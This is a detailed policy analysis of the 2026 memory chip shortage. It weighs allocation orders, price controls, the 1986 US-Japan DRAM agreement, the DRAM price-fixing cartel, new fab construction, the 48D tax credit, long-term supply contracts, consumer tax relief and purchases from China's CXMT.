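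A company ordered to build a new fab would have to risk up to $20 billion against its own judgment. It would ask for compensation, perhaps a promise that the government would buy the chips if the price collapsed. Such a promise might get the fab built, but the government would then have to support the price of memory in a glut.

### Taking wafers away from AI

Allocation orders can increase the supply of conventional DRAM without a new fab. Fortune (2026) describes the total number of wafers as fixed, so any wafer that memory makers take out of HBM can go to conventional DRAM instead. HBM took 2 percent of the makers' wafers in 2023 and should take 20 percent by the end of 2026, according to the Internet Governance Project.

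Suppose the makers process 100 wafers, 20 of them for HBM, and the government orders the makers to switch five of the HBM wafers to conventional DRAM. One unit is the number of bits on a conventional wafer.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 80 units | 85 units | up 6 percent |
| HBM | 6.7 units | 5 units | down 25 percent |
| All DRAM | 86.7 units | 90 units | up 4 percent |

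Total output rises, as the buyers would hope. But AI companies lose a quarter of their HBM, while everybody else gets 6 percent more memory. Unless Nvidia and its rivals put less HBM in each processor, they could make about a quarter fewer AI processors.

Nvidia and AMD would lose sales, and the cloud companies would lose computing power. SK hynix would probably suffer the most of the memory makers because it has moved furthest into HBM. The remaining processors would become more expensive, and the richest companies would still buy them. CSIS notes that small companies, universities and even governments are less able to absorb higher memory costs, so they might lose access to AI computing first. The administration, which has made American leadership in AI a priority, would have to explain why it was cutting the supply of AI processors.

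Buyers of phones and cars would not get all of the extra chips either. Servers account for 60 to 70 percent of memory demand, according to Jefferies analysts cited by Fortune. If servers took the same share of the five extra units, at most two would be left for all other buyers. Nvidia has also said it will use LPDDR5, a type of memory found in phones, with some of its AI processors. An order that moved wafers from HBM to LPDDR5 could therefore still end up supplying Nvidia.

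The effect would also take months to appear. A memory chip spends 12 to 16 weeks in production, according to an industry history by Valyu, a search company. The first chips from an order given in January would be finished in April or May, and some customers would still have to test them.

If conventional DRAM stays as expensive as it is now, it will probably earn more per wafer than HBM4 in 2027. Memory makers may then want to shift some capacity back to it without government intervention, and they could do so as their HBM contracts run out.

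### Reserving chips, and how buyers could cheat

A milder order would reserve existing chips for certain customers without changing how wafers are used. Moreno's request for carmakers comes closest to this. In the example with 100 units at a price of 100, suppose officials reserve 10 units, at a price of 80, for buyers who could not afford 100. The other buyers now compete for 90 units and their price rises to 110, so the order has moved the shortage to them.

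It has also given favored buyers a reason to resell, since they can pay 80 for a chip and sell it for up to 110. If enough of them do, the chips go back to the highest bidders and the favored buyers keep the difference.

Officials could prevent most of this in the car industry. They know roughly how many cars each plant builds and how much memory goes into each model, and a chip soldered into a dashboard computer is hard to resell. Memory modules for PCs are much harder to control because they fit many machines and are easy to ship. Nobody could easily check whether a small network company needed 500 modules or 1,000.

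Buyers can also order more than they need. A company that expects to receive half of its order may order twice what it needs. Inflated orders make the shortage look worse than it is, and if officials divide the chips in proportion to orders, they reward the companies that exaggerate the most. Officials could use past purchases instead, but this would favor established companies over new and growing ones.

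Hoarding is a problem even without government orders. CIGI mentions reports of hoarding by street traders and large manufacturers from Shenzhen to Tokyo to California. The three memory makers have responded by asking customers who the end users are and how many chips they need, according to TrendForce (2026). Tom's Hardware connects these checks to the last bust, when overstocked customers stopped ordering. Counterpoint Research still sees a risk of double ordering for servers.

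Burch suggests that OpenAI, the largest buyer, might be buying up memory to stop people from running AI on their own devices. Its deals with Samsung and SK hynix cover up to 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year, and she estimates that its planned Stargate data centers need about 3 million in total.

The evidence that OpenAI is hoarding chips is thin. Burch assumes 3 million circuit boards with half a wafer of memory each, which comes to 1.5 million wafers, half the total she gives. Correcting the error would make the apparent excess even larger. But she also quotes a South Korean presidential adviser who said that OpenAI wanted the 900,000 wafers in 2029. Samsung and SK hynix could together process only about 1.3 million wafers a month in early 2026. Signing for the most it might want in 2029 does not necessarily mean that OpenAI is hoarding chips in 2026. It may have been reserving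 future supply, which also raises prices for others.

Governments can help households without deciding who gets new chips. South Korea plans to give recycled PCs to vulnerable groups, according to Tom's Hardware. This adds no memory to the market, but it reuses old memory and gives buyers no reason to order more new chips than they need.

### The price floors of 1986

The United States has tried to manage DRAM prices before, but that time it wanted to raise them. Japanese companies expanded quickly in the early 1980s, and prices crashed when demand slumped in 1985. Intel and most other American makers gave up DRAM. Micron, then a small company in Idaho, asked for protection and accused its Japanese rivals of dumping (selling abroad below cost or below the price at home). By 1987 Japan had roughly 80 percent of world DRAM sales, according to Valyu.

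The two governments signed the US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement in September 1986. Its main parts worked as follows:

- The US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on the company's own costs plus a profit. The company could not sell DRAM in the United States for less.
- Japan agreed to monitor prices in other countries too, so that its companies would not dump chips there instead.
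- In a confidential side letter, Japan recognized an American expectation that foreign companies would get about 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years.

A price floor leaves sellers with chips they cannot sell. Under the demand rule used earlier, buyers take only 80 units at a floor of 120. If the fabs make 100, they have 20 too many, and some sellers will try to sell those below the floor.

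Within months, the agreement on prices had turned into government control of output. Cheap Japanese chips kept turning up in other Asian markets, and American companies complained. In early 1987 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) told chipmakers to cut production. The US government was still not satisfied, and in April President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including some computers and televisions.

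Then demand recovered as PC sales boomed in 1988, while manufacturers were having trouble with the new one-megabit DRAM chips. Spot prices for the older 256-kilobit chips more than doubled, and American computer makers could not get enough of either type. Apple raised the prices of several Macintosh models that September and blamed memory costs. It had also stocked up on expensive chips, which hurt its profits when prices fell a few months later.

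Economists disagree somewhat about how much of this was the agreement's fault. Market prices in 1988 were well above the official floors, so the floors were no longer keeping prices up. Kenneth Flamm, in *Mismanaged Trade?* (1996), puts much of the blame on the limits on production and investment that followed from the floors. In his account, MITI's guidance helped companies that had been competing fiercely to behave more like a cartel. MITI eased its guidance later in 1987, but companies that had put off buying machines could not catch up in a few months.

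Douglas Irwin, in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), focuses more on how the agreement came about, but he also blames its antidumping rules for sharp price increases. He says complaints from the computer industry forced Washington to dismantle part of the accord. A new agreement in 1991 dropped the price floors. Flamm gives more weight to the boom in demand and the trouble with the new chips, and his account better explains why prices rose sharply after the floors had stopped mattering.

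The episode partly supports SEMI. Officials who set out to fix a price ended up directing output, and buyers were harmed two years later, when demand had changed. But the episode offers little evidence about a price cap. The price floors helped sellers and encouraged them to make less, and the high prices of 1988 also helped a newcomer, Samsung, establish itself. A cap would have kept the price down and made Samsung's entry less attractive.

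An earlier slump also gives the buyers some support. A few large companies held back production and investment, and their customers ran short in the next boom. The makers' caution after the 2023 bust had a similar result, although this time no ministry organized it.

### The DRAM cartel

Memory makers have also fixed prices illegally. From about 1998 to 2002, sales managers at competing companies contacted each other to agree on what to charge large computer makers for DRAM. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in June 2002, and Micron cooperated in exchange for amnesty.

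By 2006, several companies and twelve individuals had pleaded guilty and paid more than $730 million in fines, according to Delaware's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006). Besides Samsung and Hynix, Germany's Infineon paid $160 million and Japan's Elpida paid $84 million. Delaware and 33 other states then sued seven makers, including Micron. In 2010 the European Commission fined cartel members a further €331 million.

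The 2026 plaintiffs cite this history as evidence that anticompetitive behavior keeps recurring in the industry. It does show that the same three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, were capable of conspiring, and that SEMI's view that the market is best left alone needs some qualification. The three also have fewer rivals now than in 2002, which makes coordination easier.

The cartel is weak evidence that makers are colluding in the present shortage. It fixed prices for particular customers during one of the worst slumps in the industry's history. In 2026 the makers have more demand than they can serve, so they can charge very high prices without colluding. The grounds for suspicion justify an investigation, but a price cap would punish the makers before anyone knew whether they had done anything wrong.

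In its DRAM price-fixing investigation, which began in 2002, the Justice Department offered leniency to the first company to confess, fined the others and sent some of their managers to prison. It did not cap prices. If memory makers are colluding today, the same approach would target the collusion directly without reducing the return on an honest company's new fab.

### The request for data in 2021

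The Biden administration took a gentler approach during the chip shortage that shut car plants in 2021. That September, the Commerce Department asked chipmakers and their customers for details of their production, stocks, orders and bottlenecks. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo hinted that she could compel companies that refused. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix were nervous about revealing trade secrets and withheld confidential information about their customers.

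More than 150 companies and other organizations replied, and the department published its findings in January 2022. The typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five. Fabs had been running at more than 90 percent of capacity, so the main problem was too few fabs. The department also promised to look into claims of unusually high prices for some older chips.

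The request did not increase the supply of chips, and the findings came four months after the questions. It mostly concerned older processors and other simple chips, not DRAM. But it established that the fabs were full, and SEMI and IDC disagree about whether that is true in 2026.

The department could ask the memory makers the same questions now. It would need to know how many wafers each company can process and how many it does process, how it divides them between HBM and conventional DRAM, and which orders it has turned down. If much of their capacity turned out to be idle, a price cap would look much better than it does today. The buyers' coalition has already asked the administration to track supply and demand closely. A questionnaire would not distort anybody's decisions about prices or capacity.

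## Would new factories, tax credits and long-term contracts relieve it?

SEMI wants Washington to make chip factories cheaper and faster to build, but otherwise to stay out of the memory chip market. Enough new factories would eventually end the shortage. But a large factory takes years to build, and companies have already started nearly all of those that could help before 2030. SEMI's main request, a longer-lasting tax credit, would mostly affect later factories.

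### The new fabs

Micron is the only one of the three memory makers building DRAM fabs in the United States. Micron (2026) expects the first wafers from a new fab in Idaho in mid-2027, and from a second one beside it in late 2028. In July it poured the first concrete in New York, more than three months ahead of plan, and raised its planned American spending to more than $250 billion through 2035. It gave no date for the first chips from New York, but *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산* (박, 2026) reports that production should start in 2029.

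| Project | Cost | Planned first output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Idaho, first fab | Part of the $250 billion | Mid-2027 | Under construction |
| Micron, Idaho, second fab | Part of the $250 billion | Late 2028 | Ground preparation had begun by May 2026 |
| Micron, New York | $100 billion for up to four fabs | 2029 | First concrete in July 2026 |
| SK hynix, Indiana (packages HBM, makes no wafers) | About $4 billion | Second half of 2029 | Broke ground in August 2026 |
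| SK hynix, Cheongju, Korea | About $13 billion | 2026 | Cleanroom opened in October 2025 |
| SK hynix, Yongin, Korea | About $400 billion for four fabs | 2027 | Construction of the first fab began in February 2025 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, Korea, fifth fab | Over $40 billion, by press estimates | 2028 | Construction resumed in late 2025 |
| Samsung and SK hynix, southwest Korea | Over $500 billion for four fabs | Around 2030 or later | Announced in June 2026 |

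The dates for Cheongju, Yongin and Pyeongtaek come from company announcements in late 2025 and early 2026. Some are probably earlier now, given the faster expansion that Counterpoint Research reported in September.

The Korean sums are far larger than the usual $15 billion to $20 billion for a memory fab, partly because the buildings are much bigger. SK hynix has compared one Yongin fab to six fabs the size of its new one in Cheongju. A company installs machines in such a building in stages over many years and can stop when prices fall, so the $500 billion figure gives little idea of how much memory the fabs will produce in 2028.

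Memory makers can save time by taking over a building that already has a cleanroom, though few such buildings are for sale. CSIS mentions partnerships with other chipmakers whose plants could switch to memory. In January 2026 Micron signed a letter of intent to buy a fab in Taiwan from Powerchip, a smaller chipmaker, for $1.8 billion. Micron expected substantial DRAM output there from the second half of 2027.

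### From groundbreaking to volume production

A new memory fab goes through roughly these steps:

1. Contractors level the site and bring in roads, power and water. In New York this took Micron from January to July 2026.
2. They pour the foundations and put up the frame and roof.
3. They fit out the cleanroom with air filters and pipes for gases and very pure water.
4. Equipment makers install and adjust the machines, some of which are as big as a bus.
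5. The fab processes its first wafers. Many of the early chips are faulty.
6. Customers test the chips before they agree to use them.
7. The maker adds machines and reduces the number of faulty chips until the fab reaches full output.

Announcements of new fabs usually give the date of the first finished wafers, which is well before most buyers notice any difference. Tom's Hardware's *Micron details new U.S. fab projects* reports that customer testing will follow the first Idaho wafers. If testing takes six months and increasing production takes another year, the fab will reach full output around the end of 2028, about six years after Micron broke ground there in September 2022.

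Faster permits, which SEMI also wants, would shorten the wait before construction. Micron announced its Idaho and New York projects within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2022. The Idaho fab is next to an existing Micron site. The New York site was empty and had wetlands, and its environmental reviews ended only in late 2025. New York will produce its first wafers about two years after Idaho.

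Permits explain only part of the gap. Micron was losing money in 2023 and had little reason to hurry, and it later decided to build the second Idaho fab before the first one in New York. Still, cutting a year from permitting would add a year of output at very little cost to the Treasury. Of SEMI's requests, faster permitting looks the most useful for supply, although it comes too late for the fabs in the table.

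The aim for American production is modest. According to CSIS, federal support should raise the share of Micron's memory made in the United States from under 2 percent to 10 percent in the next decade. In December 2024, the Commerce Department gave the same figures for the American share of the world's advanced memory production, not just Micron's. The department's version fits better with Micron's goal of making 40 percent of its DRAM in the United States. Micron has about a fifth of world DRAM sales, so 40 percent of its output would be about 8 percent of the world's.

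An American fab protects American buyers if a war or a trade dispute cuts off supplies from Asia. It lowers prices little more than a fab in Korea would, because the chips sell worldwide.

### When might the shortage end?

CSIS quotes Intel's chief executive, who sees "no relief" until 2028, and SK hynix's chief executive, who warns of the worst memory shortage in history and expects demand to exceed supply in 2030 even with the new plants. SK hynix has a reason to predict a long shortage publicly, since customers who expect one sign long contracts at high prices. Intel, which gives the earlier date, has the opposite interest because expensive memory hurts sales of the PCs that use its processors.

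Counterpoint Research projects that DRAM capacity will rise 50 percent from 2026 to 2028, or about 22 percent a year. That is close to SEMI's 19 percent if Counterpoint is counting bits. If it is counting wafers, and bits per wafer rise 10 percent a year, bit output would grow by about 80 percent over the two years.

Even so, Counterpoint does not expect prices to start falling for at least a year and a half, until about March 2028, because it thinks long-term agreements will hold them up. Some companies have talked about putting less DRAM in their products, and some are reusing DRAM from old data centers. Counterpoint regards both as reactions to high prices, not signs that customers are losing interest.

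Whether new factories relieve the shortage depends more on demand than on construction schedules. Suppose that in 2026 makers produce 100 units of DRAM and buyers would want 120 at a normal price. If makers produce 150 units by 2028, the shortage will still persist if buyers then want more than 150 at that price.

| Yearly growth in demand | Demand in 2028 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 145 | 5 units too many |
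| 15 percent | 159 | 9 units short |
| 20 percent | 173 | 23 units short |

A difference of five percentage points a year turns a shortage into a small glut. Forecasters have misjudged AI demand by far more than that since 2025, and have usually underestimated it.

Some relief in 2028 looks more likely than a shortage that lasts past 2030, though the exact year is uncertain. Counterpoint's projection is recent, construction dates have been moving earlier, and TrendForce already expects smaller price increases through 2027.

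### The risk of a glut

If AI companies cut their spending, memory makers could finish their fabs just as demand falls. Investors have become more worried about this. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the November sell-off to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

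Falling share prices are weak evidence about the memory market because the index covers many kinds of chip companies, and DRAM contract prices were still rising in November. But AI companies pay for part of their memory with investors' money, so nervous investors can reduce demand directly. Counterpoint Research is optimistic about memory but advises watching companies' off-balance-sheet financing, including new arrangements by Nvidia.

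A glut would help buyers at first, but memory makers would then cut production and cancel fabs, as they did in 2023, leading to another shortage. Micron left itself room to do this when it announced its $250 billion plan, promising to "remain disciplined" and to adjust its supply plans to the market. That will reassure investors, but phone makers counting on the New York fab have reason to worry.

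### How the 48D credit works

The 48D credit returns part of what a company spends on a plant that makes chips or chipmaking machines. It covers buildings and equipment that are "integral" to running the plant, as Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*. It is refundable, so a company that owes less tax than the credit is worth gets the difference in cash.

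The CHIPS Act set the tax credit at 25 percent in 2022. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 raised it to 35 percent for property that companies put into service after 2025, but did not change the deadline. Companies must begin construction by 31 December 2026 and then keep building without a long break, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper.

Raising the rate while keeping the deadline favored companies that had already started. Micron broke ground on its first Idaho fab when the rate was 25 percent, and it will get 35 percent on the machines it puts into service there in 2027. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* made the same point about an earlier Senate draft, which would have raised the rate to 30 percent and kept the deadline.

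For a $10 billion investment that qualifies in full, a 25 percent credit is worth $2.5 billion and reduces the company's own cost to $7.5 billion. A 35 percent credit is worth $3.5 billion and reduces it to $6.5 billion. Whether the credit leads to a new fab depends on what the company expects the fab to earn. The first column of the table gives the fab's expected lifetime earnings after running costs, in today's money.

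| Expected earnings | No credit (cost $10 billion) | 25 percent (cost $7.5 billion) | 35 percent (cost $6.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | Not built | Not built | Not built |
| $7 billion | Not built | Not built | Built |
| $9 billion | Not built | Built | Built |
| $12 billion | Built | Built | Built |

The credit adds a fab only in the second and third rows. In the last row, the company would have built its fab anyway, so taxpayers give it $3.5 billion without getting an additional one.

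The tax credits are worth far more than the CHIPS Act grants. The Daily Herald reported that Texas Instruments expected $6 billion to $8 billion in credits, up to five times its grant. Micron's *U.S. expansion* says the company expects all its American investments to be eligible. If only half of the $250 billion qualified at 35 percent, the credit would be worth about $44 billion, nearly seven times Micron's grants. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from a Washington think tank that supports the credit, calls it more important than the grants and loans but "comparatively unsung".

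### What SEMI asked Congress for

In its letter of 14 May 2026, SEMI asked Congress to extend the tax credit immediately by several years and to expand it to more of the supply chain. The Treasury already lets makers of blank wafers claim the credit, but not makers of the polysilicon that wafers are made from.

SEMI had made much the same request in a letter in June 2025, when memory was still easy to get. Micron signed that letter (SEMI, 2025) but not the one of May 2026. By then it had broken ground in New York and begun preparing its second Idaho site, so it had less to fear from the deadline. Samsung and SK hynix, which did sign in May, have not started any DRAM fabs in the United States and would need an extension if they ever did. The companies' decisions on whether to sign in May fit their interests well, though this may be a coincidence.

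The second request could increase supply more than the first if materials are limiting fab output. SEMI says supplies of chemicals and gases are strained, but it has not said how many wafers the industry is losing as a result.

### How much would companies build without the credit?

Supporters mostly cite totals of announced investment. The *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026), sent by a group of trade associations in May, credits the tax break with more than $640 billion of investment in 140 projects. By November, the Korean reporter 박 put the total since the CHIPS Act at more than $825 billion and 160 projects. Both totals cover everything companies announced while the credit existed, including fabs in the last row of the table above. The trade associations also say the credit has more than tripled American chipmaking capacity, a figure that must include unfinished fabs.

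SEMI (2026) forecasts that investment in American fabs and advanced packaging could rise from $24 billion in 2025 to as much as $81 billion a year by 2030, and says this growth depends on a competitive tax incentive. It does not forecast investment without one. If all $81 billion qualified, the credit would cost the Treasury about $28 billion a year.

Micron's behavior suggests that high prices are currently a stronger incentive than the tax credit. It raised its planned US investment by $50 billion in July 2026, when the credit had less than six months left, citing AI demand. But it may have been counting on an extension, and it had already started enough construction to claim the credit on a good part of the money.

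The credit probably affects where companies build more than whether they build. SEMI says South Korea refunds 20 to 30 percent of qualifying investment costs, while Taiwan and Japan have tax breaks of their own. Suppose a fab costs $8 billion in Korea after subsidies and $10 billion in the United States. The 48D credit cuts the American cost to $6.5 billion, so the maker builds in Texas. That helps anyone who wants chips made in America, but it adds nothing to the world's memory supply because the maker would otherwise have built the fab in Korea.

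In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls the credit a subsidy for data centers and wants it to expire on schedule. Data centers buy most of the memory, but a fab that exists only because of the credit also lowers prices for phone makers, so ending the credit would not help them. Michel's argument is stronger for fabs that companies would build anyway, because there the credit only raises chipmakers' profits.

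York, an economist at the Tax Foundation, prefers to let companies in every industry deduct the full cost of an investment at once. Companies normally spread the deduction over years, which makes it worth less. Congress has since done much of what York wanted in the 2025 tax law, which allows full and immediate deductions for new equipment and factories, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Working Families Tax Cuts Fuel American Manufacturing* (2026). That benefit continues after December, so a fab that starts in 2027 would still get substantial tax relief without the 48D credit.

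Extending the tax credit would probably come too late to relieve the present shortage. The fabs due to open by 2029 either started before the credit's deadline or are in Asia. A fab that starts in 2027 because Congress extended the credit would probably produce its first wafers in 2030 or later. The extension might ease the next shortage or add to a glut.

### Has Congress acted?

Congress had not extended the credit by the end of November 2026, although an extension has support in both parties. In August the Senate Finance Committee's Republican chairman, Mike Crapo, and its senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, committed to extending it in the committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*. Crapo represents Idaho, where Micron has its headquarters, and Wyden represents Oregon, where Intel has large fabs.

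On 19 November Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to extend the tax credit by five years, which went to Crapo's committee. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, called for an extension to 2032, a year longer than the bill proposes. According to 박, Gelsinger argued that neither tariffs nor the credit can replace the other, because tariffs give companies a reason to build in America and the credit makes it affordable. An older House bill would extend the credit through 2031 and open it to materials suppliers.

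*Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Politico, reported on 30 November that Congress had less than three weeks of scheduled work left and had to fund the government by 11 December. Politico's list of important bills included permitting reform, which SEMI also wanted, but not the chip credit. *Republican Hopes Fade for Passing Major Lame-Duck Priorities* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that House leaders had to cancel votes because so many Republicans were absent. The party had just lost its majorities in both chambers.

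The law firm WilmerHale's *Lame Duck, High Stakes* (2026) said in October that a bipartisan tax deal was possible but could be delayed into 2027. A delay would not necessarily end the credit, since Congress has often revived expired tax breaks and backdated them. But a company deciding in January whether to start building a fab could not count on Congress doing so.

### What long-term agreements do

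Memory makers are already using long-term agreements to make their income more predictable, without waiting for Congress. In these agreements, a customer promises to buy a certain amount of memory over a year or more. The contract may fix the price, set a floor and a ceiling, or leave the price to later talks. Some customers pay partly in advance.

Such a contract can help a maker finance a fab. The hypothetical $20 billion fab earns $8 billion in each of four good years and nothing in six bad ones, for a total of $32 billion. Under a contract with a price ceiling, it might earn only $5 billion in each good year, but the customer would guarantee purchases that bring in $2 billion in each bad year. The total would still be $32 billion (4 × 5 + 6 × 2), but the maker could make loan payments every year. A maker may therefore accept a price ceiling from Google that it would fight if the US government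 imposed it without a purchase guarantee.

Micron made a contract of this kind as a customer, agreeing to buy wafers from GlobalWafers for ten years and to invest $500 million in the company. GlobalWafers runs the only American plant for blank 300-millimeter wafers. The deal met the conditions its chief executive had publicly set for expanding the Texas plant, according to James (2026), in *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion*.

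A long-term contract guarantees sales only if the customer can honor it. In the 2000s Hemlock Semiconductor, a Michigan company, sold polysilicon years in advance during a shortage. Then the price collapsed, and SolarWorld, a German maker of solar panels, stopped buying. In 2016 an American court ordered a SolarWorld subsidiary to pay Hemlock $793 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency the next year. A memory maker that relies on commitments from AI companies to build a fab runs a similar risk, since a collapse in AI spending would hurt its contracts and its other sales at the same time.

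Long-term contracts also concentrate the shortage on buyers without them. Suppose the makers produce 100 units and buyers want 120 at the current price. If nobody has a contract and the shortage is shared proportionally, each buyer goes without 17 percent of what it wants. If large customers have reserved the 80 units they want, the other buyers want 40 but can get only 20, so they go without half. Companies too small to get a contract alone could buy together, as many American hospitals do for their supplies, but neither SEMI nor the buyers' coalition suggested this.

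Counterpoint Research describes long-term agreements as both a protection for earnings and a competitive weapon. A customer that has promised to buy from Samsung until 2029 has little reason to test a newcomer's chips. The agreements can therefore pay for new fabs while keeping out competitors that would lower prices.

Long-term contracts can also make demand look higher than it is. A server company that needs 40 units might reserve 40 from Samsung and another 40 from SK hynix, planning to drop one order later. If three companies do this, the makers see demand for 240 units when the companies need only 120. Counterpoint says phone makers scrambled to double their orders this year. A contract that makes customers pay for chips they don't take largely prevents this, but under a looser contract the makers don't discover the duplicate orders until the fabs are finished. SEMI has not said which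 kind its members have signed, which anyone would need to know to judge whether they are managing the shortage well.

### A tax credit for people who buy electronics

SEMI also suggested temporary tax relief for consumers. Most of the benefit could go to the memory makers, because the supply of memory is nearly fixed for the next year or two.

Under the earlier demand rule, price = 200 − quantity, 100 units sell at a price of 100. If the government gives buyers a credit of 20 per unit, they can pay 20 more for each one, but there are still only 100 units, so they bid the price up to 120. After the credit, buyers still pay 100 per unit, and the sellers receive all of the 2,000 the government spends.

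A credit for only some buyers works differently. The table is based on the assumption that these buyers react to prices the same way as everyone else.

| Share of demand that gets the credit | Market price | Price after the credit | Units the favored buyers get | Cost to the government | Extra revenue for sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 120 | 100 | 100, as before | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Half | 110 | 90 | 55 instead of 50 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
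| A tenth | 102 | 82 | 11.8 instead of 10 | 236 | 200 |

The last row is closest to SEMI's proposal. American households buy only a small part of the world's memory, so a credit of 20 per unit for them would raise the world price by only 2, and they would keep the other 18. But the extra chips they get would have to come from other buyers, such as a carmaker or a family in Brazil, who would all pay 2 more per unit. The households would be better off, but the sellers would gain nearly as much as the government spends.

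A credit applies to a whole phone or laptop, so its effect depends on how much memory the maker can get. If a phone maker can get memory for only a million phones, it can raise the price of each one and keep the money from the credit. Households gain the most when the maker can outbid other buyers for more memory.

How much a tax break would help a household depends on its design, and SEMI mentioned both credits and deductions. A $500 deduction for a new laptop saves $185 for someone in the top federal tax bracket of 37 percent, $60 for someone in the 12 percent bracket, and nothing for a family that owes no income tax. A credit would not help that family either unless Congress made it refundable, and even then the money might not arrive until after the family filed its tax return, months after buying the device.

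A tax credit for buyers is easiest to defend as help for poor households rather than as a way to relieve the shortage. In the earlier example, the cost of a cheap phone's parts rose from $100 to $160 because memory quadrupled in price. A refundable $60 credit, limited to one device per household and to households below a certain income, would let a family buy the phone it needs for work or school. The US federal Affordable Connectivity Program did something similar until 2024, giving low-income households up to $100 off a laptop or tablet, along with cheaper internet service.

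Sending those households $60 in cash would probably be better still. A family with a working phone could spend the money on food, and would have no reason to add to the demand for scarce chips by buying electronics just to collect a tax credit. SEMI's members would sell fewer chips if households received cash, which may be why SEMI asked for a credit tied to electronics.

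## Should American companies be allowed to buy Chinese memory chips?

The quickest remedy on offer is to buy from China's existing memory makers, which requires no new fab. CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is a large maker of DRAM, and YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) is a large maker of NAND flash. American companies have mostly avoided both. *Apple reportedly seeks clearance to source CXMT chips* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, summarizes a Financial Times report that Apple began lobbying Washington in June 2026 for clearance to buy from CXMT.

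### How much the Chinese makers could supply

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9 percent of DRAM revenue by Counterpoint's count. Estimates from around the start of the year mostly put its capacity at 250,000 to 300,000 wafers a month, compared with about 1.3 million for Samsung and SK hynix together. YMTC had roughly a tenth of the NAND market in 2025, and CSIS says its share is rising. CXMT matters more than YMTC for the shortage because NAND prices have begun to fall.

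CXMT makes the kinds of memory that phone and PC makers need. The Component Club's *Could China Dominate the RAM Market?* (2026) lists DDR5 for computers and LPDDR5X for phones, made on a process about three years behind the leaders'. The chips meet industry standards, so a buyer of ordinary laptops would probably not notice the difference. CXMT is much further behind in HBM.

But CXMT has almost no chips to spare. Its fabs were full in August, and Yang (2026) warned in *Trump weighs Apple China chip deal as CXMT runs full* that Apple might not get the chips it wanted even with political approval. According to Zafar (2026) in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*, Chinese phone makers are also short of memory and get priority on CXMT's output.

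To estimate roughly what a deal could achieve, suppose Apple put 12 gigabytes of CXMT memory in every iPhone it sells in China, about 45 million a year.

- CXMT's 16-gigabit chip holds 2 gigabytes and measures 67 square millimeters. About 970 fit on a wafer, and if 80 percent of them work, the wafer yields about 1,550 gigabytes.
- The iPhones need 540 million gigabytes, or about 350,000 wafers a year.
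- That is 29,000 wafers a month, around a tenth of CXMT's capacity and about 1 percent of the world's DRAM.

Apple could then put 540 million gigabytes of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron memory into phones for other countries. But Xiaomi and other Chinese companies would have lost the same amount and would go to the same three suppliers to replace it. Apple would be better off, but the world would have no more memory than before.

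ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* gives a much higher estimate, that free access to the American market could raise the world's supply of commodity DRAM by more than 25 percent. But it calls this calculation naive and says a flood of Chinese chips is unlikely. The estimate is wrong because CXMT's chips are already part of the world market. Every chip CXMT sells to a Chinese company is one that company does not have to buy from Samsung.

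Opening the American market would increase supply only if it led CXMT to build more fabs than it otherwise would. CXMT already sells everything it makes, so it doesn't need orders from Apple to justify expanding, and American export controls on chipmaking machines limit how fast it can expand.

### What American law forbids

An American company can legally buy standard memory chips from CXMT or YMTC. Four sets of rules make this risky or awkward, and press reports often confuse these rules with one another.

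| Rule | Chinese maker affected | What it restricts | Does it stop Apple from buying standard chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1260H list (Pentagon) | CXMT and YMTC | Pentagon contracts with the companies | No |
| Entity List (Commerce Department) | YMTC | Exports of American goods, software and technology to the company | No |
| Export rule on advanced chip fabs (Commerce Department) | CXMT | Exports for use in such fabs in China | No |
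| Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act | CXMT and YMTC | Federal purchases of products containing their chips, from 23 December 2027 | No, but federal agencies could not buy the devices |

The 1260H list names companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's military. The list serves as a warning to private buyers. The Pentagon first added CXMT in January 2025. Global Times' *CXMT's lawsuit pushes back against groundless US tech bullying* (2026) reports that the Pentagon published a notice removing the company in February 2026, withdrew the notice the same day, and listed CXMT again in June. CSIS says the Pentagon removed and relisted YMTC in the same way and never explained why.

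CXMT sued the Pentagon on 28 August, as AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reported. CXMT says its chips are for civilian and commercial use and that the Pentagon had no evidence for the designation. A Shanghai lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) expects the case to test whether broad ties to a Chinese ministry or to the state-asset regulator are enough to make a company "military". He says judges have recently been willing to examine the Pentagon's evidence against other Chinese companies. Even if CXMT wins, the ban on federal purchases will remain, because Congress named the company in the 2023 act.

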